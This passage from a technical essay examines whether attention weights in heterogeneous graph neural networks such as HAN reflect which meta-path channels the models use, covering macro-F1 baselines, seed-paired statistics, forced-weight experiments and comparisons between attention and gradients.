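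The 0.17 in the example is the macro-F1 from always predicting the same class when there are three classes of equal size. That class has precision 1/3, recall 1 and F1 0.5, and the other two have an F1 of 0. Random guessing is another possible baseline. Opitz shows that its macro-F1 is at most one divided by the number of classes, and that it reaches this limit only when the guesses follow the true class proportions. With a baseline of 0.33, the shares become 0.405 and 0.105. The difference between them is still 0.30, but channel 1's share is now 3.9 times channel 2's instead of 2.6 times. Statements such as "channel 1 deserves 72% of the credit" therefore mean little without the baseline.

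For HAN, a classifier that uses only each node's own features may be the most informative baseline. A movie counts as its own neighbour on every meta-path, so both channels include the words of its plot description. With a constant-prediction baseline, the channels' shares therefore include whatever those words achieve alone. If a plot-only classifier scored 0.45, the shares would shrink to 0.345 and 0.045 and come closer to measuring what the graph connections add.

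### Pairing the scores by seed

A training run depends on its random seed, the number that fixes the initial parameters and the other random steps. Some runs turn out better than others in every setting. Subtracting scores within a run removes this shared variation, because

$$\mathrm{Var}(X - Y) = \mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Y) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X, Y).$$

Here are invented macro-F1 scores for five runs:

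| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Mean | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 0.800 | 0.840 | 0.820 | 0.860 | 0.780 | 0.820 | 0.032 |
| Uniform | 0.790 | 0.820 | 0.810 | 0.845 | 0.770 | 0.807 | 0.029 |
| Difference | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.004 |

The learned weights scored higher in all five runs, by similar amounts, but a chart of the two means with their standard deviations would suggest no difference because the error bars would overlap heavily. The 95% confidence interval for the mean difference is 0.007 to 0.019 when calculated from the pairs, and −0.031 to 0.057 when the ten scores are treated as unrelated.

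Pairing can also help when each seed produces two separately trained systems. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, trained simulated governments with and without a basic-income policy on 22 shared seeds. The estimated effect on wealth inequality was −0.039, with an interval of −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing and −0.097 to 0.018 without.

Pairing helps only when the two scores are positively correlated, and Sharma notes that a negative correlation makes it less efficient than using independent seeds. The correlation could be negative between two single-channel settings if the runs that learned to use channel 1 well handle channel 2 badly. Post-training forcing takes both scores from the same model, so the paired interval is still correct in that case, and an interval that ignored the pairing would be too narrow.

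### What five runs can show

A standard deviation describes how much individual runs vary, while a confidence interval describes how uncertain their mean is. With $n$ runs, the usual 95% interval extends $t/\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations to each side of the mean, where $t$ comes from Student's distribution and is larger for small samples. Jiang and colleagues' error bars for their forced settings show standard deviations over five runs. A 95% interval around each mean would be about a quarter wider than those bars for five runs, and less than half as wide as the bars for 20 runs. Neither interval would measure the uncertainty of the paired difference, as *Robustness of AI Models to Synthetic Data in Color Image Classification* points out about its own results.

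| Runs | Half-width of the 95% interval, in standard deviations | Smallest possible two-sided sign-flip $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.48 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1.24 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 1.05 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.002 |
| 20 | 0.47 | 0.000002 |

The last column concerns a test that does not assume normally distributed differences. If forcing had no effect and the differences were symmetrically distributed, each paired difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. The tester flips the signs in all $2^n$ possible ways, as *Multiple testing* (2026) describes, and counts how many patterns give a mean at least as far from zero as the observed one. For the five runs above, two of the 32 patterns do, the original and the one with every sign reversed, so $p = 0.0625$. Five differences cannot give a lower p-value, however large or consistent they are.

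Researchers have overlooked this limit. Du (2025), in *When +1% Is Not Enough*, counted a gain as significant only if it had both a positive interval and a sign-flip $p$ below 0.05, and reported that no gain met this rule with three seeds. None could have, because the smallest possible $p$ was 0.25. Du expected the rule to detect moderate effects from five seeds on, but $p$ cannot fall below 0.05 with fewer than six. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) reports the same mistake in a draft, about a result of five wins and no losses.

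Making several comparisons raises the number of runs needed further. A two-channel model has three forced settings to compare with the learned one. The Holm correction limits the chance of any false alarm by multiplying the smallest of the three $p$-values by three and the next by two, and leaving the largest unchanged. At least seven runs are then needed to get a corrected $p$ below 0.05. *GraphNetz* (da Costa and Modenesi, 2026), a benchmark for graph networks, used ten seeds, and the paired $t$-test and a rank-based test agreed on all 18 comparisons between models on three citation graphs.

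A test that can reach a low $p$ in the best case may still have low power, meaning a low chance of detecting a real effect. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) gives an approximate formula for the number of seeds needed for 80% power, which simplifies to $n \approx 7.85\,(\sigma_d/\delta)^2$, where $\sigma_d$ is the standard deviation of the paired differences and $\delta$ is the true effect. If $\delta$ is 1 point and $\sigma_d$ is 2 points, the test needs 32 seeds. If $\sigma_d$ is 1 point, the formula gives eight seeds, though it slightly underestimates the number needed for such small samples.

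With only five runs, a non-significant difference between learned and uniform weights is therefore poor evidence that the weights don't matter. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) recommends setting the smallest effect of interest in advance and claiming "no important benefit" only if every effect in the interval is smaller than that. In the invented example, a tester who cared only about effects of 2 points or more could say that choosing weights brought no important gain, although the gain was probably real.

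The finite test set adds uncertainty. Takahashi and colleagues calculated 95% intervals of 0.804 to 0.936 for micro-F1 and 0.562 to 0.817 for macro-F1 in their 100-case example. The macro-F1 interval is almost twice as wide because a third of the score depends on a class with seven cases. This uncertainty is smaller for the graph datasets in Jiang and colleagues' experiment, which have between 2,125 and 2,857 test nodes. More training runs do not reduce it, since all runs share the same test nodes. More test nodes also do not replace training runs, so a tester should not treat five runs on 2,000 nodes as 10,000 independent observations.

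### Choosing the best setting on test data

Two of the three differences subtract the best single-channel score, which is subject to the same selection bias as the best of many subsets. If two channels are equally good and their measured scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 point, the higher score will exceed the true value by 0.56 points on average. With ten equally good channels, the average excess is 1.54 points. This bias makes the gain from mixing and the complementarity look smaller than they are, and it could hide a real benefit of about one point.

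Choosing the channel on validation data avoids this bias, but the tester must still decide whether to use one channel for all runs or the best one in each run. If channel 1 scores 0.80 in half of the runs and 0.70 in the rest, and channel 2 does the reverse, the best channel in each run averages 0.80, while either fixed channel averages 0.75. The 0.80 average suits questions about individual trained models, and the 0.75 average suits questions about the channels in general.

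### Changes that leave macro-F1 the same

Macro-F1 depends only on how many nodes each class has, how many the model assigns to it, and how many of those assignments are correct. If predictions change but these counts don't, the score stays the same. Suppose class A has ten nodes, and the model correctly classifies only the first five in the learned setting and only the other five in a forced setting. In both settings, it assigns the remaining five to class B and assigns five class B nodes to class A. If all other predictions stay the same, the macro-F1 response is zero, even though the predicted class of all ten nodes has changed.

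To catch such changes, the tester can compare predictions node by node and count how many went from right to wrong, from wrong to right, and from one wrong class to another. The change in accuracy is the second count minus the first, divided by the number of nodes. The share of changed predictions includes all three. The two numbers complement each other. *Instability Floors* (2026) found in simulated audits of clinical language models that a test based on the direction of change almost never detected effects that alternated between cases, while a count of changed answers could not distinguish a consistent shift from changes that cancelled out.

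Macro-F1 also does not measure confidence. If a forced setting changes a movie's genre probabilities from (0.95, 0.03, 0.02) to (0.55, 0.40, 0.05), the predicted genre and the score stay the same. The tester can measure the shift on a scale from 0 to 1 by taking half the sum of the absolute changes, here 0.40, and can average it over the test nodes. Jiang and colleagues define one of their channel-importance scores using a similar divergence between the output probabilities with and without a channel.

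A shift in confidence in a forced-attention test needs careful interpretation because it can come from the fused embedding's scale alone. If a single-channel setting only lengthens HAN's fused embedding, the predicted class stays the same, but the probabilities move towards 0 and 1.

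## When the macro-F1 response shows that attention reflects use

The macro-F1 response measures how a model's score changes with its attention weights, but people who read the weights usually want to know which channel the model uses. According to *Toward Explainability in Multimodal Recommendation* (2026), a survey of recommender systems that combine text, images and sound, the weights "directly measure how much each modality contributes to the recommendation decision". *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (2025) instead argues that attention "reflects alignment, not causal influence", where alignment means which parts of one input the model matches to which parts of another. A table of forced attention settings can support either view for a particular model, but only with assumptions about how weights, predictions and scores are related.

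### Weight, contribution, dependence and utility

"Importance" can mean a channel's attention weight $\beta_m$, its contribution $\beta_m h^{(m)}$ to the mixture, the trained model's dependence on it, or its utility for the task. Dependence concerns changes in the model's own predictions rather than the true labels, which determine utility. Here, a model "uses" a channel if its predictions depend on that channel.

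A channel's attention weight doesn't match its contribution when one channel's embedding vectors are longer than another's. For this reason, *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) treats raw attention and attention multiplied by vector length as separate explanation methods.

A channel can also contribute heavily to the mixture without affecting the predictions. Suppose channel 1 gives every film the embedding $(5, 0)$, while channel 2 gives $(0, 1)$ or $(0, -1)$ depending on the film. With equal weights, the mixture is $(2.5, \pm 0.5)$ and channel 1 has a contribution weight of 0.96. If the head predicts comedy when the second coordinate is positive and drama otherwise, the predictions depend entirely on channel 2. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) describes the same situation in a one-layer text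 classifier. If the final layer maps a word's vector to zero, the word has no influence through that vector, however much attention it gets.

Dependence and utility can differ too. If the sign in channel 2 matches the true genre for only half of the films, the model depends completely on a channel that predicts genre no better than chance. Channel 1 might also have a third coordinate that records the genre perfectly but that the head ignores. Another model could then do the task with channel 1 alone, although this one can't. The single-channel macro-F1 therefore measures a channel's utility to one trained head, which may be much lower than the utility of the information in the channel.

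Sajjadi Mohammadabadi and colleagues found a gap of this kind in synthetic health data with one uninformative channel. Their model gave heart, brain, activity and speech data an average weight of 0.250 each. Removing the heart data lowered the model's AUC by 0.037, while removing the speech data raised it by 0.002. AUC measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, from 0.5 for chance to 1 for a perfect ranking. They therefore report attention, predictive contribution and sensor reliability as three separate quantities.

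### The argument behind the test

The step from single-channel scores to a conclusion about attention has two premises:

1. If attention reflects use, the channel with more weight matters more to the model's predictions.
2. A channel that matters more to the predictions scores higher when it gets all the weight.
3. So if attention reflects use, the order of the single-channel scores matches the order of the weights.

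A match between the two orders is weak evidence that attention reflects use, because with two channels it happens half the time by chance. A mismatch would show that attention does not reflect use, but only if the argument's second premise is true of the model.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned similarly that if attention explains a text classifier's prediction, the weights should correlate with other measures of importance, and different weights should produce different predictions. For one negative film review, their model put most weight on the word "waste", but weights concentrated on "was" gave practically the same output with every other parameter unchanged. Randomly shuffling that review's weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) also changed the attention weights of trained classifiers,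 and concluded that attention predicts importance "noisily".

The second premise is reasonable when channels carry separate evidence and the model weighs that evidence well. Suppose there are two equally common classes. Channel 1 points to the right class 90% of the time and channel 2 does so 70% of the time, with independent errors. The best classifier adds the log-odds, which are $\pm\log(0.9/0.1) = \pm 2.20$ from channel 1 and $\pm\log(0.7/0.3) = \pm 0.85$ from channel 2. The sum always has the same sign as channel 1's term, so reversing channel 1 changes every prediction and reversing channel 2 changes none. Channel 1 therefore matters more, and it also scores higher alone (0.90 against 0.70), as the premise requires.

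### Redundant channels

The premise fails when both channels carry the label. Let both embeddings be $+1$ for a comedy and $-1$ for a drama, let the head predict from the sign of the mixture, and let the learned weights be 0.9 and 0.1. The model is right about every film in all four settings, so the single-channel scores are tied. With the learned weights, however, the model depends much more on channel 1. Reversing channel 1 for a comedy turns the mixture from $1$ into $-0.8$ and changes the prediction, while reversing channel 2 gives $0.8$ and leaves the prediction unchanged. The weights therefore correctly describe which channel the model uses, despite the tied scores.

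A small change to the example reverses which channel scores higher alone. If channel 1 has the wrong sign for 5% of the comedies and 5% of the dramas, the learned model misclassifies them and scores 0.95. Channel 1 alone also scores 0.95. Channel 2 alone scores 1 despite its weight of 0.1, although the larger weight is still on the channel that determines the predictions. This mismatch is evidence that the model relies on the worse channel, not that the attention weights misdescribe what it relies on.

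Channels are often redundant. *AnySleep* (Grieger, Raskob and colleagues, 2026) presents a network that assigns sleep stages from any set of electrical recordings of the brain and eyes. The worst single channel, from the back of the head, gave a macro-F1 of 0.710, while pairs of channels gave 0.726 to 0.760. In a related test, seven channels gave 0.771. These experiments varied which channels the network received and did not force its attention weights. Training had also varied the number and type of channels at random, which prepared the network for missing ones. When a model's channels are this similar, small differences between single-channel scores are weak evidence of which channel it uses.

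### Channels that work only together

The premise also fails for an exclusive-or task, in which the class depends on whether two signals differ. Each channel below carries one signal, equal to 1 or −1. The head predicts "differ" if the mixture is within 0.5 of zero and "agree" otherwise.

| Signal 1 | Signal 2 | True class | Uniform mixture | Channel 1 only | Channel 2 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
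| 1 | 1 | agree | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | differ | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | differ | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | agree | −1 | −1 | −1 |

With uniform weights, the model is always right. With all the weight on either channel, it always predicts "agree", and its macro-F1 falls to 1/3 if the four cases are equally common. Someone who looked only at the single-channel scores would conclude that neither channel matters, although reversing either signal changes every prediction. The example also casts doubt on the first premise, because any weight on channel 1 between 0.25 and 0.75 gives a perfect score. A model could therefore have weights of 0.7 and 0.3 while depending equally on both channels.

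HAN cannot represent a pure case of this kind because its classifier is linear, though a classifier with a hidden layer could. If each signal is visible in only one channel, HAN's score for "differ" minus its score for "agree" is a sum $f(s_1) + g(s_2)$. A correct classifier needs $f(1) + g(-1)$ and $f(-1) + g(1)$ to be positive, and $f(1) + g(1)$ and $f(-1) + g(-1)$ to be negative. But each pair adds up to $f(1) + f(-1) + g(1) + g(-1)$, which would have to be both positive and negative. Poor single-channel scores in HAN therefore need another explanation.

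One of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi and colleagues' synthetic datasets contains an interaction of this type between heart and brain features. For logistic regression, which adds up the features, removing the heart data raised AUC by 0.004 and removing the brain data raised it by 0.002. The same removals lowered the attention model's AUC by 0.074 and 0.071, while removing speech lowered it by only 0.024. Attention ranked the channels better here than in the additive datasets. The rank correlation between its weights and the removal effects averaged 0.40 with 360 simulated people and 0.70 with 1,440, but the average weights still lay between 0.245 and 0.255, so they looked uniform.

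### Different weights, same performance

The first premise assumes that the size of a weight has a fixed meaning. The fusion formula alone does not give it one. Take a model with weights $\beta$ and choose any other positive weights $\beta'$ that sum to one. If every embedding $h^{(m)}$ becomes $(\beta_m / \beta'_m)\,h^{(m)}$, each channel contributes exactly what it did before:

$$\sum_m \beta'_m \left(\frac{\beta_m}{\beta'_m}\, h^{(m)}\right) = \sum_m \beta_m h^{(m)}.$$

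An encoder that ends in a linear layer can absorb the factor into its last matrix. Two models could therefore make identical predictions for every input even if one had weights of $(0.9, 0.1)$ and the other $(0.1, 0.9)$. If they had a linear head with no offset, as HAN does, their single-channel predictions would also be identical, so the order of the single-channel scores could match the weights of at most one model.

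Separate training runs produce different attention weights. Grieger and colleagues trained their sleep network three times and compared the weights on 614 recordings that had the same four channels. The network combines its channels in 13 attention modules at different depths. The pattern of weights across these modules differed between runs, and some deep modules gave a single channel an average weight of up to 88%. The runs still performed similarly, with a standard deviation in macro-F1 of at most 0.012 on each of 21 test datasets.

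The recordings contained the same information in every run, so weights that differ between runs cannot measure that information. They could still reflect dependence, because each run may use the channels differently at a given depth. One module can also compensate for another. The four channels had similar weights when averaged over all 13 modules, and Grieger and colleagues infer from this that the network uses all of them. Forcing the weights of one module in each run would help to separate these possibilities, since macro-F1 should change more when a run loses its most heavily weighted channel if it relies on that channel.

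How much the weights vary between runs depends on the data. *Attention is not not Explanation* compared eight random seeds and found the attention weights stable for sentences from film reviews but close to arbitrary for medical records without a diabetes diagnosis. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) also singled out the diabetes records for unstable attention. A likely reason is that a few words identify the patients who have diabetes, but no particular word identifies those who don't, so the weights in their records can fall almost anywhere without affecting the prediction.

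A model can also learn to perform well with weights that someone has chosen for it. *Attention is not not Explanation* trained new classifiers to reproduce a base model's predictions while attending to different words. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), this succeeded, but the new weights were closer to the original ones than those Jain and Wallace had found by changing the weights alone. Meister, Lazov and colleagues suggest in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) that the retrained models move information between the vectors they attend to. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) mentions a method for producing deliberately deceptive weights, and the first premise is false for a model with such weights.

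### What each pattern of scores supports

With these exceptions in mind, the common patterns of results support the following conclusions.

| Pattern | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Learned close to the best single channel, and above uniform | One channel is nearly enough for this head, and equal weights do harm. If that channel also has the most weight, attention has picked a useful channel. | The other channel may carry the same information. Uniform weights may do harm only because the embeddings differ in scale. |
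| Uniform above learned | The learned weights are not the best ones for this trained model. If they are concentrated on one channel, this is over-commitment. | The model may really depend on the channel it overweights, in which case attention still reflects use. |
| All settings equal | The choice of weights hardly affects the score, so the score gives no reason to rank the channels. | The channels may be redundant, or information they share may decide the class. Individual predictions may still change. |
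| Single channels poor, uniform good | The head needs the mixture. | The channels may interact or complement each other, or the head may fail on embeddings it never saw unmixed. |
| The less-attended channel scores higher alone | The weights do not rank the channels by utility for this head. | The model may depend on the worse channel, as its weights suggest. |

None of these patterns establishes that the model depends on a channel, because macro-F1 compares predictions with the true labels. Dependence can be measured more directly by how often the predictions in each single-channel setting agree with those in the learned setting. In the example where channel 1 is wrong for 5% of films, the learned predictions agree with channel 1's for all films and with channel 2's for 95%. Agreement therefore correctly identifies channel 1 as the one the model uses, even though channel 2 predicts the true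 labels better and so has the higher macro-F1.

This measure also has blind spots. If two channels always point to the same class, both always agree with the learned predictions, and we can tell which one the model follows only by altering one of them. In the exclusive-or example, each single-channel setting agrees with the learned predictions half of the time, which does not show how the channels work together.

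Several training runs make the comparison stronger. If attention reflects use, runs with more weight on the actor path should also make predictions closer to those of the actor path alone. This check works even when the same channel has the larger weight in every run.

### Why gradients are not an independent check

Researchers often compare attention with gradients, which measure how strongly a small change in some part of the model would affect the output. Jiang and colleagues do this with MP-AEA, the rank correlation across training runs between a meta-path's attention weight and its contribution score, which is a gradient score by default. Because the attention weight is itself a factor in the gradient, the comparison is not an independent check on attention.

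Let $L$ be the loss for one node and $g = \partial L / \partial h$ its gradient at the mixture. If the attention weights stay fixed, a small change $dh^{(m)}$ in one embedding changes the mixture by $\beta_m\, dh^{(m)}$, so

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h^{(m)}} = \beta_m\, g, \qquad \frac{\lVert \partial L / \partial h^{(m)} \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial L / \partial h^{(k)} \rVert} = \beta_m .$$

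Every channel gets the same vector $g$ multiplied by its own weight. After normalisation, the gradient score is the attention weight, and the two would agree perfectly even in a network that nobody had trained. Jiang and colleagues list the norm of this gradient as one possible contribution score. In their experiments they go back one step further, to the input features of each channel. With $J_m$ for the matrix of derivatives of the embedding with respect to those features, the score becomes

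$$s_m = \beta_m\, r_m, \qquad r_m = \lVert J_m^{\mathsf T} g \rVert .$$

The factor $r_m$ adds new information about how sensitive the encoder is in the direction that matters to the head, but the gradient score still contains $\beta_m$. Suppose that over many runs the logarithms of $\beta_1/\beta_2$ and $r_1/r_2$ are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, so that encoder sensitivity is unrelated to attention. The rank correlation between $\beta_1$ and channel 1's share of the gradient score is still 0.5 by Kendall's measure and 0.69 by Spearman's. (Both measures are 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones.) A low correlation is more informative, because encoder sensitivity must have either varied enough to hide the common factor or offset it.

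The factor $\beta_m$ belongs in the gradient score, because a small change in a channel with little weight has little effect on the mixture. But it also makes attention and gradients agree to some extent by construction, so zero is the wrong baseline for that agreement. Dividing the gradient score by $\beta_m$ and correlating the result with attention would be a fairer test. Jiang and colleagues say that MP-AEA measures "consistency, not necessarily correctness".

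### When the weights depend on the embeddings

The full gradient has a second term, because a change in an embedding also changes the attention weights. Let $w_m = a(h^{(m)})$ be the score that goes into the softmax, with the same scoring function $a$ for every channel. Raising $w_m$ increases $\beta_m$ at the expense of the other weights and moves the mixture towards channel $m$:

$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial w_m} = \beta_m \big(h^{(m)} - h\big).$$

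Adding this route to the direct one gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h^{(m)}} = \beta_m\, g \;+\; \beta_m \Big[g \cdot \big(h^{(m)} - h\big)\Big] \nabla a\big(h^{(m)}\big).$$

The attention weight multiplies both terms. Lopardo and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a text classifier with one attention layer and several heads, and note that it partly explains why gradients correlate with attention. They caution that it may not hold for deeper models.

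With two channels, $h^{(1)} - h$ equals $\beta_2\,(h^{(1)} - h^{(2)})$, so the second, indirect term has the same factor, $\beta_1\beta_2$, for both channels. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the direct terms have factors of 0.9 and 0.1, and the indirect terms both have a factor of 0.09. The gradient scores can therefore differ from the weights, most easily for the channel with the smaller weight. In HAN the indirect term is usually tiny for a node's own embedding, because the score $w_m$ is an average over all nodes and one node changes it very little. The term could be larger in an explainer that runs the model on a small neighbourhood around each node, such as Jiang and colleagues', if the model recomputes its weights there.

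Experiments with text are consistent with this. Jain and Wallace held attention fixed when they computed gradients. For a simple encoder that handles each word separately, the average Kendall correlation between attention and gradients was 0.48 to 0.84, depending on the dataset and class. For a recurrent encoder, in which each vector depends on many words, it was 0.08 to 0.47. Meister and colleagues found that attention correlates better with the gradient importance of the vectors it multiplies than with that of the original words. Jain and Wallace also removed words one at a time. The correlation between attention and the effects of removal was again higher for the simple encoder, by about 0.375 on average, so the built-in factor cannot be the whole explanation.

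Multiplying the gradient by the embedding gives a score that accounts for the embedding's length and direction. In HAN, the score of class $c$ is $\sum_m \beta_m\, u_c \cdot h^{(m)}$, where $u_c$ is the classifier's vector for that class. With the attention weights held fixed, the product of gradient and embedding is exactly the channel's term in this sum, which is negative when the channel lowers the class score.

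### A low weight also slows learning

The factor $\beta_m$ also affects training, because it scales the gradient that reaches each encoder. With weights of 0.95 and 0.05, the second encoder gets a gradient one nineteenth as strong as the first, other things being equal. A channel that loses weight early may therefore end up with a poorly trained encoder, which tends to keep its weight low. When the tester later puts all the weight on this channel, it scores badly. The low score matches the low weight, but both could result from poor training rather than a lack of useful information in the channel.

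The strength of this effect depends on the training algorithm. Jiang and colleagues used Adam, which divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its size, largely cancelling a constant factor such as 0.05. They also used weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero. In the common version that adds the decay to the gradient before Adam's division, the decay does not shrink with $\beta_m$, so it is stronger relative to the learning signal in a channel with a small $\beta_m$.

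The attention scores learn from a similar expression:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_m} = \beta_m\, g \cdot \big(h^{(m)} - h\big).$$

Training raises a channel's score if moving the mixture towards that channel would reduce the loss. This depends on whether the channel is better than the current mixture, not on how much it could achieve alone. If two channels' embeddings differ only in directions that do not affect the loss, the expression is zero for both, so the training error favors neither. Their weights then depend on the starting values and on whatever else changes during training. This may be one reason networks with redundant channels, such as the sleep network, end up with different weights in different runs.

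### Is agreement with other methods a fair test?

*A Song of (Dis)agreement* raises the broader objection that attention should not have to agree with other explanation methods at all. In it, Neely, Schouten and colleagues compared attention with five methods that assign importance to words. For DistilBERT, a small transformer language model, the methods hardly agreed with one another. Even two approximations of the same Shapley-style score had an average Kendall correlation of only 0.04 to 0.18 across five datasets. If the methods used to judge attention disagree with each other, attention's disagreement with one of them is not evidence against it.

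They give two further reasons. The first is that explanations can look alike and still have unrelated rankings. In one sentence, nearly all the methods highlighted the word "technically", but their average correlation was 0.01 because they ordered the remaining words differently. The second is that there may be no single correct ranking. They recommend checking explanations against human intuition for the use at hand. This helps judge whether an explanation is sensible, but it is a poor way to discover that a model uses the wrong channel.

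The objection is weaker for some models. In the same experiments, when the classifier was a recurrent network, the five methods agreed fairly well with each other on film reviews, with correlations of 0.44 to 0.97, but attention correlated with them at only 0.11 to 0.25. Jain and Wallace had also found that gradients and word removal agreed more with each other than either did with attention. In these cases the other methods agreed enough to serve as a common standard, and attention did not meet it. The problem of long rankings also mostly disappears in a model with two channels, because they can be ranked in only two ways.

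Low agreement may also come from reading the weights too simply. In graph networks with several attention layers, researchers had usually averaged an edge's weights over the layers. In *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, Shin, Li and colleagues (2024) instead multiply the weights along each path to the target node and add up the paths. For example, if an edge has a weight of 0.25 in the last layer and 0.9 in the layer before, and the signal from the earlier layer then passes through another weight of 0.25, the edge's importance is $0.25 + 0.9 \times 0.25 = 0.475$. These scores matched the models' behaviour and the known correct answers in synthetic data much better than simple averages did. The same method suits HAN's two levels of attention, since a neighbour's vector is weighted in the mixture by the product of its node-level weight and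 the weight of its meta-path.

Researchers who know the right answer, or who intervene on the model, don't have to use one explanation method to judge another. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi and colleagues built synthetic datasets in which they knew how much signal each channel carried. The rank correlation between this signal and the effect of removing the channel averaged 0.37. The correlation between attention and the removal effects averaged 0.07 across their additive datasets. Serrano and Smith used changes to the weights as the standard and found many cases in which gradients predicted the effects of those changes better than the size of the weights did. Forced settings can serve as the standard for fusion attention in the same way. The macro-F1 response needs only the model and the true labels, so it avoids the objection of Neely and colleagues, which applies to MP-AEA because that measure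 needs a second explanation method.

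## Results on three heterogeneous graph datasets

Jiang and colleagues forced the attention weights of HAN and HAN-GCN on three datasets and also compared the learned weights with gradient scores. In two of the six combinations of model and dataset, the results seem to conflict. HAN-GCN's attention on IMDB agrees with the gradient scores more closely than any other in the study, yet the model predicts better with equal weights than with its learned weights. On DBLP, one meta-path is clearly more useful than the other, but HAN's attention does not agree with the gradient scores.

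### Datasets and settings

The three datasets are versions of those Wang and colleagues used when they introduced HAN, and each version has two meta-paths. The DBLP version leaves out the path through shared terms.

| Dataset | Task | Meta-paths | Training, validation and test nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | Sort papers into research categories | Shared author, shared subject | 600, 300, 2,125 |
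| DBLP | Sort authors into research areas | Shared paper, shared conference | 800, 400, 2,857 |
| IMDB | Sort movies into genres | Shared actor, shared director | 300, 300, 2,339 |

Over five runs, Jiang and colleagues compared each model's scores under its learned weights with its scores under the three forced settings, including the equal weights they call "Balanced". The paper shows these scores in bar charts rather than a table, so its text describes the direction of the differences more than their size.

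### HAN-GCN as the cleaner probe

Jiang and colleagues consider HAN-GCN the cleaner test because its encoder, unlike HAN's, can't choose neighbours within a meta-path. They cite earlier benchmarks in which a well-tuned graph attention network was competitive with models built for heterogeneous graphs. That network weights neighbours but has no separate channels for meta-paths, so choosing neighbours can partly replace choosing meta-paths.

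A simplified model is a good probe only if it still does the task well. In *Simple and Efficient Heterogeneous Graph Neural Network*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2022) removed each kind of attention from HAN in turn and averaged macro-F1 over 20 runs with different data splits.

| Model | DBLP | ACM |
|---|---|---|
| HAN | 92.59 | 90.30 |
| Without node-level attention | 92.75 | 90.61 |
| Without semantic-level attention | 92.19 | 89.78 |

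Removing node-level attention did not hurt performance, so a model like HAN-GCN should lose little on these two datasets. Yang and colleagues concluded that semantic-level attention is essential, which is a strong conclusion to draw from a gain of about half a point. Their comparison did not include IMDB, where the most surprising forced-weight result occurred.

HAN-GCN's results also vary more between runs, at least when part of the graph is missing. Jiang and colleagues tested several explainers, which are methods that rank the nodes or edges behind a prediction, by running the models on only the highest-ranked parts. On ACM, with the edges chosen by the explainer GNNShap, the standard deviation of macro-F1 was 1.1 points for HAN and 10.6 for HAN-GCN. If HAN-GCN's scores vary as much under the forced settings, five runs are very few for comparing them.

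### Scores under forced weights

On ACM and DBLP, the model scored nearly as well with all the attention weight on the stronger path as it did with its learned weights, but much worse with all the weight on the weaker path. The paper's text refers to the paths only by number, but the stronger one on DBLP is presumably the conference path, since Wang and colleagues derived the labels in their version of the dataset from conferences.

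The stronger path alone therefore does nearly as well as the mix on these two datasets. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the two paths differ materially in how much task-relevant information they carry. The stronger path's score is good evidence that it carries much of this information. The weaker path's score is less clear evidence that it carries little, because a path that had little weight in training may also have a poorly trained encoder.

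The IMDB result was different, and it is the study's clearest case of attention weights that are bad for the task. HAN-GCN's attention collapsed towards one path, and the balanced setting had a higher macro-F1 than the learned weights. Jiang and colleagues suggest that attention "can over-commit to one channel and miss complementary evidence".

The scores are enough to establish over-commitment, but establishing that the two paths provide complementary evidence also requires a comparison with the less-weighted path alone. If nearly all the weight is on path 1, the learned score will be close to the score from path 1 alone. For example, if that score is 0.48, the balanced score is 0.51 and path 2 alone scores 0.45, the mixture beats both paths, and they probably do complement each other. If path 2 alone instead scores 0.53, the learned weights favor the worse path, and the balanced setting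 helps by moving some of the weight to the better one. The written account compares the balanced setting only with the learned weights, which isn't enough to distinguish these cases.

The result also stands out among six combinations and comes from five runs of one model, too few for a sign-flip test to reach significance. Over-commitment is not a fixed property of IMDB either, since Wang and colleagues' equal-weight version of HAN did worse there than the ordinary HAN in three of four comparisons.

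Overfitting could explain why attention settles on a poor mixture. Jin, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *GCN for HIN via Implicit Utilization of Attention and Meta-paths*, argued that models with two levels of attention often fail to select meta-paths "due to severe overfitting". They proposed replacing explicit attention with a multi-layer graph convolutional network that selects meta-paths indirectly. HAN-GCN has only the upper level of attention and still over-committed on IMDB, so the problem doesn't require two levels.

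IMDB has 1,256 features per movie but only 300 labelled training movies, so a model may be able to fit the training labels almost perfectly from one path. Moving weight to the other path would then barely reduce the training error, even if it would help on new movies. ACM also has more features (1,902) than labelled papers (600), so attention could become lopsided in the same way. If it favoured the stronger path, the damage would be hard to see, because that path does nearly as well alone.

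### How MP-AEA compares attention with gradients

The forced settings show how well a model can do the task with different weights. MP-AEA instead asks whether runs that give a meta-path more attention also have predictions that are more sensitive to it. Jiang and colleagues compute it with MetaXplain, their protocol for applying existing explainers to each meta-path's graph separately. The default version has four steps:

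1. For each test node, take the class that the model predicts and compute the loss for that class.
2. For each meta-path, find the gradient of this loss with respect to every node's input features, and add up the lengths of these gradients. Call the total $s_v^{(m)}$ for node $v$ and path $m$.
3. Convert the totals to shares for each test node, then average the shares over the set of test nodes $\mathcal{T}$:

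$$S_m = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|} \sum_{v \in \mathcal{T}} \frac{s_v^{(m)}}{\sum_k s_v^{(k)}}.$$

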